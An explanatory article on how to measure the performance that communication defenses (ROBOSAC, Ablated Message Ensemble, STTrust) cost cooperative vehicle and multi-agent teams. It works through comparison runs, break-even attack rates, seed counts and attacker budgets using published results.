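# Measuring the Cooperative Performance Lost to Communication Defenses

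## Why defending a team's messages can cost performance

A communication defense limits the harm that corrupted messages do to a team of vehicles, robots or software agents that share what they observe. A defense that rejects suspicious messages or reduces their influence will also do this to some honest ones, so the team can perform worse than it would have without the defense, even when nobody is attacking.

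In road traffic, safety can depend on a single message. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a moving obstruction with a large truck that hides a running pedestrian from the car behind it. Better sensors on the car would not help, but if the truck has sensors and a radio, it can send the pedestrian's position to the car. *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a car passing another infers a blind spot ahead of it and gets confirmation by message.

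If the car runs a defense that rejects the truck's message, the car again fails to detect the pedestrian. In the simulated traffic of *TruckV2X* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025), an articulated truck typically hid 10 to 30 objects from a connected car. In more than 60% of cases, the truck's own sensors picked up over 80% of the objects hidden from the car, while a roadside sensor unit mostly picked up 40 to 60%. These figures are upper limits on what sharing could recover. Still, the vehicle that blocks the car's view often has the best view of what is behind it, so a defense that rejects its messages often loses the most useful ones.

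### Partial observation and messages

The car's situation is an example of partial observation, in which each agent sees only part of the scene. The usual mathematical model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which N agents share an environment. At each step, an agent makes its own observation, sends a message to each teammate and receives up to N − 1 messages. It then chooses an action based on its own history and those messages. The receiver (called the "ego vehicle" in papers on vehicles) is the agent that gets the messages and must decide how far to use them. An honest message comes from a non-attacking teammate and arrives unaltered.

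*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) isolates the effect of messages in a small test world called FoodCollector. Nine agents move around a plane, each searching for food of its own color with six short-range sensors. An agent that comes across a teammate's food sends that teammate its own location and the distance to the food. The agents' actions do not otherwise affect one another, so any difference in reward between agents with and without messages is due to the messages. Agents with messages earned much more.

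FoodCollector has a fixed protocol, in which a person decided what each number in a message stands for. Connected vehicles can also use a fixed protocol to send lists of detected objects, and the standards bodies SAE International and ETSI have each published a format for these lists. In a learned protocol, training determines what the agents send. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) contrasts two such designs. In RIAL, an agent picks a message from a discrete set once per time step. In CommNet, agents exchange continuous values over several rounds within a step. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) trained agents that guard a computer network to develop low-cost messages and defensive tactics together. Many vehicle systems also send learned content. Each car passes its sensor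 data through part of a neural network and transmits the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers that the receiver merges with its own.

The protocol affects what a receiver can check. A receiver can compare a listed object directly with its own map, but a feature map is not directly interpretable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, therefore run each teammate's feature map through the object detector separately and examine the detected objects.

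### How researchers score the teams

The evidence on defenses comes from two research communities that measure performance differently. One studies multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, and usually reports the reward a team collects, the share of games it wins and the time it takes to finish. Reward has no natural unit, so the meaning of a ten-point loss depends on the task. In FoodCollector, an agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten all its food, and another 1 point whenever it hits poison, so a ten-point loss could mean 20 extra steps of searching.

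The other community works on vehicles and mostly scores object detection by average precision (AP). A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough. Overlap is the space the two boxes share divided by the total space they cover. AP is a single number, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, that combines precision (the fraction of drawn boxes that are correct) and recall (the fraction of real objects found) across all the detector's confidence settings.

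A team's detection score depends on how much its boxes must overlap the true ones. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an undefended team without attackers scored 0.91 on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset, when the required overlap was 0.5, and 0.85 when it was 0.7. Some studies use segmentation instead, in which the system labels each patch of the scene, for instance as road or vehicle, and the score is the overlap between the labeled area and the true one.

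Wang and colleagues point out that AP penalizes all misses equally. Two defenses could therefore result in the same AP even if one makes a car miss a parked van 80 meters away and the other makes it miss a pedestrian in front of a truck.

### The attacker

Attackers in this literature act at test time, after the agents have trained on clean messages. In Sun and colleagues' version, the attacker can change up to C of the N − 1 messages that reach a receiver in any way, where C is less than half of N − 1. The receiver does not know which messages are false. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) also make the attackers anonymous, so a receiver can identify them only by the content of their messages.

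In the vehicle studies, the attacker is usually a compromised car that alters its own outgoing messages to hide a real object or insert a fake one. Cryptographic authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it does not prevent this attack because a compromised vehicle still holds valid credentials, as Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *GCP*. Faulty sensors and radios can also corrupt messages. Sun and colleagues include these faults in the same threat model, reasoning that an accident is no worse than a deliberate attack.

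### What a defense can do with a doubtful message

The simplest response to a suspicious message is to discard it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) proposed ROBOSAC in *Among Us*. The receiver detects objects from its own sensors, and then again with messages from a random group of teammates. It accepts the group if the two results differ by no more than a set threshold, and otherwise tries another group. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) also removes teammates that it identifies as malicious.

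A second approach is to outvote corrupted messages. Sun and colleagues propose Ablated Message Ensemble, which computes an action from each possible small subset of the messages and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous. For example, eight incoming messages make 28 pairs, and if an attacker controls two of the messages, 15 of the pairs contain no corrupted message.

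Discounting is more gradual. Mitchell and colleagues estimate how likely each teammate is to be truthful from how well its message fits with those of nearby agents, whose observations should overlap. They use that estimate to weight the teammate's influence. With full confidence in every teammate, the team behaves as if it had no filter, while a teammate judged very unlikely to be truthful has no influence.

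A defense can also reconstruct the message by replacing doubtful content with an estimate of what an honest sender would have sent. Sun and colleagues cite a method by Xue and colleagues that does this with an anomaly detector and a message reconstructor, and that handles one corrupted message.

The remaining option is adversarial training, which attacks the receiver during training so that it learns to tolerate bad messages. In the 2022 experiments of Sun and colleagues, it protected no better than ordinary training because the attacker could change messages without limit. Li and colleagues warned in 2023 that it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar attackers and may slightly reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues list recent defenses that combine robustness training or trust weighting with the detection of attackers.

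### Why honest messages suffer

Some of the loss occurs even when the defense treats no teammate as suspect. If an agent votes over pairs of messages, each vote draws on only two of them, so no vote can account for all the relevant information when the best action depends on three teammates' observations. Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets of messages gave higher reward without an attack but weaker protection under one.

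Other losses come from mistaking honest teammates for attackers. Honest vehicles' detectors also make errors, especially at long range, and a sensitive test will pick those errors up. Liu and colleagues measured how often several defenses flagged honest vehicles before any attack had begun, in simulated scenes with three to five vehicles. MATE, which keeps a running trust score for each vehicle, flagged 22 to 28% of them. LUCIA, which scores disagreement between feature maps, flagged 25 to 27%. ROBOSAC flagged under 3%, but it also caught fewer than 6% of the attackers, who were tampering with only one to three objects. SABER, the method Liu and colleagues propose, flagged at most about 1.5% of honest vehicles before the attack and caught far more attackers than ROBOSAC did. So false rejection on the scale of MATE's is avoidable, at least in these simulations. These percentages don't measure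 lost AP, because MATE and LUCIA reduce a distrusted vehicle's influence without necessarily cutting it off, and a flagged vehicle may have had nothing new to contribute.

Another difficulty, which better detectors do not remove, is that the information most valuable to a receiver is about what it cannot see, and this is also the information it can least check. Lin and colleagues call this verification asymmetry, and some attacks exploit it. If the truck's message includes a parked car that the receiver can already see, the receiver can confirm it but gains almost nothing. Learning about the pedestrian is worth a great deal, but the receiver's own sensors provide no evidence either way. Tao and colleagues make the same point from the attacker's side, noting that a victim can hardly tell whether a detection in its blind area is real help or a fake.

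ROBOSAC's acceptance test shows how the asymmetry reduces performance. The test measures how much the receiver's results change when it adds teammates' messages. A teammate that only repeats what the receiver already sees causes no change and passes. Each object a teammate adds makes the change larger, whether the object is real or invented. A looser threshold therefore accepts more false additions as well as more honest ones.

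SABER makes the receiver less dependent on its own view by comparing each vehicle's reports with those of the other vehicles. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict can stay unresolved if only one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot and it has about the same trust and evidence behind it as the attacker. This could happen to the truck, which may well be the only vehicle that can see the pedestrian.

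A defense can also check messages over time, since invented objects tend to appear, jump or vanish in ways that real ones do not. In a defense that Lin and colleagues built on this idea, the receiver uses a new teammate's messages only after that teammate has sent five consecutive consistent frames. If the car has just come within range of the truck, the first warnings about the pedestrian go unused.

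How much performance a defense loses depends on how far the teammates' knowledge overlaps. In InventoryManager, Sun and colleagues' second test world, ten distributors restock three products and tell each other what their customers ordered. All the customers' orders reflect the same underlying demand, so each message is one more sample of the same quantity, and losing one should make the estimate only slightly worse. Voting defenses assume that honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions, and where that holds they should reduce performance only slightly. They have much less overlap to rely on when one agent knows something that no other agent does, as in FoodCollector, where perhaps only one teammate has passed the food.

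### Trusting everyone or ignoring everyone

Every defense falls somewhere between trusting all messages and ignoring them all. A receiver that trusts everyone gets the full benefit of honest messages but has no protection. In the OPV2V tests by Lin and colleagues, a standard attack by a malicious teammate cut an undefended team's AP from 0.85 to 0.04 at the 0.7 overlap requirement. In some of Sun and colleagues' experiments, undefended agents under attack did worse than agents that never communicated.

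A receiver that ignores every message can't be misled by false ones, but it also gets nothing from true ones. When no attacker is present, the communication gain is the difference in score between a team that trusts its messages and one that ignores them, and the clean cost of a defense is how much it lowers the trusting team's score. Li and colleagues describe the designer's problem as one in which the receiver cannot fully trust its teammates but still needs them because its own view is too limited.

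Several defenses reach one or both of these extremes at the ends of their settings. If an agent in the voting defense reads all eight messages at once, there is only one vote, so the defense offers no protection. If every weight in the discounting scheme is set to zero, the agent acts without its teammates' messages. ROBOSAC can reach the same result without anyone choosing it, because the receiver uses only its own sensors when every sampled group fails the test.

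## Choosing the comparison runs and calculating the loss

A tester can learn little from one score about how much performance a defense loses. If a car with a defense scores 77 AP while a teammate attacks it, the defense may have preserved nearly all the benefit of the messages or lost half of it. To find out which, the tester has to run the same team on the same scenes once without the defense, once without the attack and once without any messages.

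### The six runs

A complete test has six runs. In the labels, U stands for an undefended team, D for a defended team and S for a silent team, which sends no messages. 0 means no attack and 1 means an attack. The last column shows the AP that Li and colleagues published for ROBOSAC in 2023, at an overlap requirement of 0.5.

| Run | Defense | Messages | ROBOSAC example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | off | all honest | 81.3 |
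| D0 | on | all honest | not reported (78.0 as a stand-in) |
| S0 | none | none | 63.5 |
| U1 | off | some corrupted | 39.7 |
| D1 | on | some corrupted | 77.3 |
| Ideal removal | perfect knowledge of who is attacking | only the honest ones | not reported |

Calculating the performance lost to a defense when there is no attack requires both D0 and U0. A paper with only attacked runs can show a large improvement from U1 to D1 without showing this loss. D0 must be compared with U0 because D0 alone doesn't show how well the team would have done with all its messages.

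S0 is needed to judge how large the loss is. A three-point loss is minor if messages add eighteen points, but it cancels the benefit if they add only three. S0 also shows whether the team would do better without communicating. In a robustness test by Lin and colleagues, half a meter of noise in the vehicles' positions led the defense to reject every teammate, honest or not, and the car scored 0.57 at the 0.7 overlap requirement using only its own sensors. Under Pretend Benign, an attack that exploits verification asymmetry by altering what the receiver can't check, the same detector scored 0.42 without a defense, so the car would have done better ignoring all messages.

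U1 shows whether the attack does any harm. If it doesn't, a defended team that scores well under it has not been shown to resist attacks. Standen and colleagues found that some of their attacks on undefended teams improved the teams' performance, which they took as a sign that the agents had not learned as well as the attack method assumed. Lin and colleagues had a similar result on V2XSet, another simulated driving dataset, where one attack raised an undefended team's AP from 0.87 to 0.90 at a lenient overlap requirement of 0.3.

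Ideal removal matters as a comparison because a team with an attacker also loses that vehicle's honest sensor data. In the OPV2V tests by Lin and colleagues, an undefended team scored 0.85 when all its teammates were honest, and 0.80 when the testers removed only the malicious one. The 0.05 difference is what that vehicle would have contributed if honest. A defense that works by discarding messages can't recover that contribution, however accurate it is, so 0.80 is the fair target for D1.

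U1 and D1 must also use the same attack. Li and colleagues trained one detector to withstand projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts a message in small steps to cause as many detection errors as possible. The detector scored 75.6 against that attack but 43.2 against another, Carlini & Wagner. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks. A tester who took U1 from one attack and D1 from the other would calculate a benefit that applies to neither attack.

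### Four calculations

The six runs give four numbers:

- clean cost = U0 − D0
- share of gain lost = (U0 − D0) / (U0 − S0)
- recovery under attack = (D1 − U1) / (ideal removal − U1)
- break-even attack rate = (U0 − D0) / [(U0 − D0) + (D1 − U1)]

Dividing the clean cost by the communication gain gives the share of gain lost, which can be compared between a game and a driving dataset. A share of 0 means the defense doesn't reduce performance when nobody attacks, 1 means the team no longer benefits from its messages, and anything above 1 means the team does worse than one that doesn't communicate. Research on saving bandwidth already uses this scale in reverse. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to stop sending messages that don't affect the team's results, and reports what fraction of the performance gap between no communication and full communication the quieter agents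 still cover. The share of gain lost is one minus that fraction.

Recovery describes only the attacked runs. On OPV2V, STTrust, the defense that Lin and colleagues propose, scored 0.77 under Pretend Benign, compared with 0.42 for no defense and 0.80 for ideal removal, so its recovery was 0.35 / 0.38, or 92%. Using the clean score of 0.85 as the target would have given 81%, because the loss of the attacker's view would have counted against the defense. Neither figure involves D0, so a defense could recover 92% under attack and still substantially reduce performance when there is no attack.

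The break-even rate weighs the two situations against each other. Let q be the fraction of runs in which an attack takes place. An undefended team can expect to score (1 − q)·U0 + q·U1 on average, and a defended team (1 − q)·D0 + q·D1. These are equal when

(1 − q)(U0 − D0) = q(D1 − U1).

The left side is the clean cost multiplied by how often the team incurs it, and the right side is the benefit under attack multiplied by how often the team receives it. Solving for q gives the formula in the list. The defense has a net benefit only above that rate.

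The break-even calculation gives a point lost when there is no attack the same weight as a point saved during one. Someone who cares mostly about the worst outcomes may reasonably run a defense even when attacks are well below its break-even rate. The calculation still shows them how much average performance they are giving up for the protection.

### ROBOSAC as a worked example

Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset in which several vehicles scan the same intersection with lidar. Their scene has six vehicles, so each receiver has five teammates, one of which attacks. The receiver looks for a group of three teammates that passes its consistency test, trying up to seven groups per frame.

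AP was 81.3 with all five teammates honest and no defense, 78.0 with three honest teammates, and 63.5 for a vehicle on its own. Reading only three teammates therefore lowers AP by 3.3 points. The communication gain is 81.3 − 63.5 = 17.8 points, so the share of that gain lost is 3.3 / 17.8, or 18.5%.

Under attack, the undefended team's score fell to 39.7, while the team defended by ROBOSAC scored 77.3, a benefit of 37.6 points. The break-even attack rate is 3.3 / (3.3 + 37.6), or about 8%. At that rate, both teams average 77.9. If attacks occur in 1% of runs, the undefended team averages 2.9 points more than the defended one. If they occur in 20%, the undefended team averages 4.9 points less.

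Switching the radios off is never the best choice with these numbers, because ROBOSAC under attack still scores almost 14 points higher than a lone vehicle. A team without a defense would do better with its radios off once attacks affected more than 43% of runs, which is the communication gain of 17.8 points divided by the 41.6 points lost to an attack.

The calculation uses 78.0 in place of D0, the score of a defended clean run, which the paper does not report. The 78.0 is the score of a team that uses input from three honest teammates without testing it. The substitution is accurate only if some honest group passes the test in every frame. When none does, the receiver falls back on its own sensors and the score drops from about 78.0 to 63.5.

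The attacked runs suggest that this picture of ROBOSAC is roughly correct. When Li and colleagues allowed one try per frame, the receiver found three honest teammates in 45% of frames, and AP was 69.8. Assuming an AP of 78.0 in those frames and 63.5 in the rest, the weighted average is 70.0. With three tries the success rate was 77%, which predicts an AP of 74.7, and the measured AP was 74.8. With five tries it was 96%, which predicts 77.4, and the measured AP was 76.6. AP doesn't average exactly across frames, so the predictions shouldn't be expected to match perfectly, but the score seems to depend mostly on how often the receiver finds a group it can use.

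A real D0 run could show a clean loss larger or smaller than 3.3 points. If honest groups failed the test throughout 5% of clean frames, the same blend would give a D0 of 77.3 instead of 78.0. The clean loss would rise to 4.0 points, the share of gain lost to 22%, and the break-even rate to almost 10%. The loss could also be smaller than 3.3 points, since ROBOSAC can estimate the proportion of attackers and read all five teammates when it finds none.

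Calculating recovery requires the score of a team with exactly four honest teammates, which is also missing. If more honest teammates always raise the score, it lies between 78.0 and 81.3, and recovery is between 90% and 98%. Raising the overlap requirement to 0.7 changes the other results only slightly. The clean cost becomes 3.8 points, the share of gain lost becomes 19%, and the break-even rate becomes just under 10%.

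### Checking the break-even rate directly

A tester can also vary the attack rate and see where the two teams' scores cross. Lin and colleagues came close to doing this when they tested STTrust against an attacker that acts only some of the time. They averaged the results over six detectors at the 0.7 overlap requirement:

| Frames under attack | No defense | STTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
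| 60% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 33% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.78 |

So the break-even rate is between a fifth and a third of frames, and probably nearer a fifth. Even though the defense rejects nearly every attack, the car would be better off running it only if an attacker were active more than 20% of the time.

The formula gives a similar answer. The six undefended detectors average 0.89 without an attack. There is no defended clean run here either, so 0.78 stands in for D0. The clean cost is then 0.11, the benefit under constant attack is 0.45, and the break-even rate is 20%. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes. In the study's main results for the same six detectors, STTrust averages 0.81 under constant attack, and using that figure for both D0 and D1 would lower the break-even rate to 15%.

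There are two reasons not to expect exact agreement. First, the derivation assumes that the undefended score falls linearly as attacks become more frequent. With half the frames under attack, this predicts 0.61, but the team scored 0.71, probably because AP pools the detections from all frames and ranks them by confidence instead of averaging one score per frame. Second, STTrust can permanently blacklist a teammate, so its score in the frames between attacks depends on what happened earlier and may differ from the score of a team that has never been attacked. For defenses with memory, it's safer to define the attack rate over whole drives or episodes than over frames.

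### When there is no break-even rate

The formula is valid only if the defense helps under attack. If D1 is not above U1, the defense lowers the score when there is no attack and doesn't raise it when there is one, so no attack rate can justify it. The formula still returns a number in this case, but it is meaningless. Suppose the defense lowers the clean score by 3 points. If it also lowers the attacked score by 1 point, the result is 3 / (3 − 1), an attack rate of 150%. If it lowers the attacked score by 16 points, the result is 3 / (3 − 16), or −23%. A tester should check that D1 − U1 is positive before dividing.

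Both kinds of failure appear in Lin and colleagues' 2026 tests of ROBOSAC against the Pretend Benign attack. With one detector, the team scored 0.53 both with and without ROBOSAC, at an overlap of 0.5. With another detector that combines teammates' features differently, it scored 0.46 with ROBOSAC and 0.62 without. ROBOSAC's test let the attacker through in 99.7% of cases with this second detector, so the receiver was presumably discarding honest teammates while keeping the malicious one. The 8% break-even rate from 2023 therefore applies to one kind of attack, and ROBOSAC has no break-even rate against Pretend Benign on these detectors.

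Even the choice of overlap requirement can determine whether a defense appears to help or hurt. On V2XSet, against an earlier attack that alters feature maps, ROBOSAC scored 0.84 at an overlap of 0.3, while the undefended team scored 0.90. At 0.5, ROBOSAC scored 0.83 to the undefended team's 0.81, and at 0.7 it scored 0.72 to 0.26. The attack apparently left most objects detectable but shifted their boxes. The defense would therefore seem harmful to someone who needs to know only that a car is there, but essential to someone who needs its exact position.

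If a defense doesn't reduce performance when there is no attack and improves it under attack, its break-even rate is zero and the team should always run it.

### When messages add little or nothing

The share of gain lost has the communication gain as its denominator, and that gain depends partly on the task's settings. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) includes a hunting game that penalizes agents for failing to cooperate. Communication did not seem critical at a penalty of 0.50, but the agents could not solve the task without it at 0.75. The same message-discarding defense might therefore look harmless at the lower penalty and ruinous at the higher one.

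The gap between the comparison runs also depends on the training method. In *HiComm*, Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained teams to break into a simulated company network. In some teams, each member saw only its own part of the network, while in others, members also saw everything their teammates saw. With one learning algorithm, the teams scored 1,436 and 1,763, a gap of 327 points. With another, they scored 990 and 2,110, a gap of 1,120. A defense that lowered the score by 100 points would lose 31% of the gain in the first case and 9% in the second. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the narrower gap barely separates the communication methods they compared. The ranking of those methods changed too, with one beating their own by 96 points under the first algorithm but trailing it by 387 under the second.

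As the gain approaches zero, the ratio becomes very large and small errors dominate it. When the gain is negative, the ratio can have the wrong sign. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained a simulated swarm of 25 aircraft to reach a target together, cutting more of the links between them as training went on. In testing, the swarm succeeded 35% of the time with no random link failures and 62% of the time when three quarters of the links failed. Jiang has no firm explanation, but suggests that training with broken links pushed each aircraft to act more decisively on its own.

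Suppose a defense that discards messages raised this swarm's success from 35% to 50%. If we use 62% as a proxy for the silent score, the share of gain lost would be (35 − 50) / (35 − 62), or 56%. By this formula, the defense would appear to have destroyed more than half the value of communication, even though it improved the team's success by 15 points.

Testers can avoid this problem by checking U0 − S0 first. If its confidence interval includes zero, they can't use the task to measure how much performance a defense loses by limiting communication, and they need a harder task or one where the agents see less. The clean loss in raw points is still worth reporting, since a defense can reduce performance in other ways.

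### Getting the silent score

To run a team without messages, a tester can either mute a team that learned to rely on them or train a new team that never had any. The two methods can give very different results. In StarCraft battles, a common test for cooperating agents, Zuo and colleagues found that a team trained without messages won 77% of its games on the Corridor map. MASIA, a method trained with unrestricted messages, won an average of about 7% across tests in which the testers dropped between 10% and 100% of its messages.

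Communication on Corridor looks essential if S0 comes from the muted team, but it may add nothing if S0 comes from the team trained in silence. The quiet agents that Zuo and colleagues trained sent about 1% of the possible messages and had a 73% win rate, about the same as the team trained in silence.

Muting is useful for measuring how much a particular team's performance would drop if its communication failed. But it overstates the value of messages, because a team meant to work silently would not be trained to depend on them. The silent team used to calculate the share of gain lost should therefore be trained separately, without messages. Zhao and colleagues give their silent agents the same message inputs as the others but fill them with zeros, so the network architecture stays the same and only the information changes.

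### Comparing like with like

The defended and undefended teams should also be identical except for the defense. Researchers often introduce a defense as part of a new system, with its own network and tuning, and compare that system with someone else's older one. The measured difference in performance then includes the effects of all the other changes.

Lin and colleagues tested six undefended combinations of detector and fusion method on the same clean OPV2V data, and the scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. That 16-point range is about five times the loss on clean data in the ROBOSAC example. With STTrust and under attack, the best of the six scored 0.85, which is higher than the weakest scored with no defense and no attack. Comparing those two results would wrongly suggest that the defense improved performance.

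Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,000 experiments with three learning algorithms, varying settings such as learning rate and network size. In 9 of 18 tasks, those settings influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did. If the defended team is tuned for a week and the undefended team runs on default settings, the measured loss will be too low. Giving each team the same number of tuning attempts is fairer than giving both the same settings, since a setting that suits one may handicap the other.

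Scoring only the victim also understates the loss. An attacker often targets one agent, but every agent on the team runs the defense and loses some reward because of it. Suppose a team has nine agents whose rewards are summed. The defense lowers each agent's reward by 1 point in clean runs and raises the victim's reward by 20 points under attack. From the victim's scores alone, the break-even rate is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. For the team, the clean loss is 9 points. Under attack, the victim gains 20 points but the other eight agents still lose 1 each, so the net benefit is 12 points. The team's break-even rate is therefore 9 / (9 + 12), or about 43%.

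Team averages avoid this if every run uses the same average. Li and colleagues give some of their ROBOSAC results for one named vehicle. Its undefended score under attack is 44.2 instead of 39.7, and the benefit of the defense is 33.7 points instead of 37.6. With the same clean loss of 3.3 points, the break-even rate would be 9% instead of 8%. The shift is small here, but it comes only from the choice of results.

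### How many episodes and seeds

The clean performance loss is often only a few points, which makes it hard to measure. Suppose both teams win about 90% of their games, so the variance of each game's result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If each team plays n games, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of √(0.18 / n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Setting 1.96 × √(0.18 / n) equal to 0.03 gives n ≈ 770, so each team must play about 770 games to measure the difference to within 3 points.

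With 100 episodes per team, the interval is about 8 points either way, which could hide most of the losses discussed so far or make a loss appear where none exists. Evenly matched games require more episodes, about 2,130 per team at a win rate near 50%. Halving the width of the interval always takes four times as many episodes.

Those figures apply to two particular trained teams and don't account for variation between training runs. The same code can produce a much better or much worse team with a different seed, which is the number that starts a program's random choices. Running more episodes doesn't capture this variation, because it only measures the same teams more precisely.

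Jiang's swarm experiment shows how unreliable an average over five seeds can be. The 35% success rate came from five seeds, with a standard deviation of 31 points between them. When Jiang repeated the experiment with five other seeds, the average was 71%. Success still rose as links failed, this time to 89%. With that much variation, a comparison between two teams with five seeds each has a 95% interval of roughly 45 points either way. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take more than 800 seeds per team. Most tasks vary far less between seeds. If the standard deviation is 3 points, about eight seeds per team would be enough.

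Pairing can considerably reduce the number of seeds needed. If the defense works on agents that have already finished training, the tester can run each trained team with and without it, from the same starting positions, and average the differences. A lucky seed then raises both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out. Pairing isn't possible when the defense changes the training itself, so those comparisons need more seeds.

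*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* recommended in 2022 that researchers give a 95% interval for every task and publish their raw evaluation data. Zuo and colleagues report such intervals over five seeds. Raw data would be especially useful for clean costs, because the share of gain lost and the break-even rate are ratios, and readers can't work out their uncertainty from averages alone. With a score for each seed, anyone can resample the seeds many times, recalculate the ratio each time and measure how much it varies.

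Driving datasets have a similar problem because neighboring frames show nearly the same cars in nearly the same places. The ROBOSAC results come from one scene of 100 frames, taken five times per second, so they cover 20 seconds at one intersection and provide far less evidence than 100 separate scenes would. Li and colleagues' tables contain four scores (77.3, 77.5, 77.8 and 77.9) for what appear to be the same settings, two of them for the single vehicle. The 3.3 points lost to the defense when there is no attack are well outside that range of variation, but the 0.7-point difference between the stand-in and the defended score under attack is not. Rerunning one scene also can't show how much the loss would change at another intersection, where the two teammates that the receiver leaves out might be the only ones with a view of something important.

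## Deciding how many attackers to assume

Many defenses need an attacker budget, which is the assumed number or fraction of messages an attacker can corrupt. A larger budget usually lowers performance when there is no attack, because the defense still relies on fewer messages at a time. The trade-off is clearest in Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), the voting defense that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, where a formula links the budget to the number of messages an agent can read at once.

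### How AME trains and votes

At each step of training, an agent in a team of N randomly picks k of its M = N − 1 incoming messages and chooses an action using only those messages and its own history. The number k is the ablation size. Because the selection changes at every step, the agent learns to act on any k messages, whoever sent them. This trained policy is called an ablated policy.

After training, the agent runs this policy on every set of k messages and collects the suggested actions. With eight messages and k = 2, that makes 28 suggestions per step. The agent then takes the action suggested most often. If the action is continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component instead.

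An attacker can influence only the suggestions that draw on at least one corrupted message. Lowering k reduces the share of suggestions affected, but it also leaves each suggestion with less information from uncorrupted messages.

### From the attacker budget to the ablation size

The median stays within the range of the honest suggestions as long as more than half of all suggestions come from honest messages alone. Suppose three honest suggestions for a car's speed are 40, 45 and 50, and an attacker controls two more. If the attacker sets both to 1,000, the median is 50, and if it sets both to 0, the median is 40. An attacker who controlled three of the five suggestions could set the median to any value.

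Let C be the number of corrupted messages. There are (M choose k) ways to pick k messages from M, and (M − C choose k) of those sets contain only honest messages. For continuous actions, AME therefore requires

(M − C choose k) / (M choose k) > 1/2.

For an agent that receives eight messages, the honest share of the sets is as follows, assuming that each attacker corrupts one message:

| Ablation size (k) | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
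|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 75% | 54% | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 36% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% | 7% |

The largest k that satisfies the condition is 3 for one attacker, 2 for two attackers and 1 for three. With one attacker, k = 4 narrowly fails because the honest share is exactly half. With four attackers, no value of k works because half of the messages are already corrupt.

In this team, each additional attacker in the budget reduces the number of messages each suggestion is based on by one. At k = 1, no suggestion can combine information from two teammates. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that satisfies the condition, so that the agent gives up no more information than the budget requires.

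### The extra condition for discrete actions

An honest majority isn't enough when the agent votes on separate actions, because honest suggestions can split among several of them. AME therefore also requires the winning action to have more votes than there are sets containing a corrupted message:

votes for the winner > (M choose k) − (M − C choose k).

With eight messages, two attackers and k = 2, the right side is 28 − 15 = 13, so the winner needs at least 14 votes. At least one of those votes must come from a pair of honest messages.

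A designer can't confirm this condition in advance, because it depends on how much honest teammates agree, but the agent can check it at every step by counting votes. The condition can be hard to meet. If the attackers steer all 13 corrupted pairs to one bad action, 14 of the 15 honest pairs must agree on a different action. AME may still choose well when the condition fails, since real attackers rarely control the votes of every corrupted pair.

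Even when the condition holds, the winning action need not be the one that most honest pairs prefer. Suppose 13 honest pairs suggest going left and two suggest going right. If attackers steer all 13 corrupted pairs to the right, the agent goes right by 15 votes to 13. The guarantee still holds because two honest pairs suggested going right.

### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proved limit on what any attack within the budget can do, including attacks not yet invented. For discrete actions, if both conditions hold at every step, AME's certificate guarantees that the attacked agent's total reward is no lower than the lowest total the ablated policy could collect in a clean run, across all possible selections of messages.

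For continuous actions, the guarantee is

attacked reward ≥ clean reward of the ablated policy − (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ).

ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions within the range of honest suggestions, and ε_P is the largest difference between any two of those actions in the probabilities of what happens next. γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and V_max is the largest possible absolute value of the total reward. The subtracted term shrinks as honest suggestions agree more closely and as small changes in action matter less.

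The subtracted term can be large even when honest suggestions barely differ in their effects. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, V_max is 100. With ε_R and ε_P both at 0.01, the term equals (0.01 + 0.99) / 0.01 = 100. The certificate would then not rule out the attacked agent losing its entire return.

Both certificates compare the attacked agent with the ablated policy in a clean run. Neither includes the undefended team's clean score, U0, so neither limits how far the defense can lower that score. In an extreme case, training could produce a policy that ignores its messages. All 28 pairs would yield the same action, no attacker could change it, and the certificate would hold, but the team would lose its entire communication gain.

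### How reward changed with the ablation size

Sun and colleagues varied k in their 2022 experiments with FoodCollector, where nine agents look for food, and InventoryManager, where ten distributors restock products. They tested each setting with no attack and with two corrupted messages. Their main comparisons average five training seeds.

A larger k raised reward without an attack and lowered it under attack in InventoryManager and in the discrete-action and continuous-action versions of FoodCollector. Sun and colleagues judged k = 2 a good balance, and it is also the largest value that satisfies the majority condition for two attackers in both worlds. Above k = 2 the certificate no longer applied, but AME still did better under attack than the undefended agents and the agents with adversarial training.

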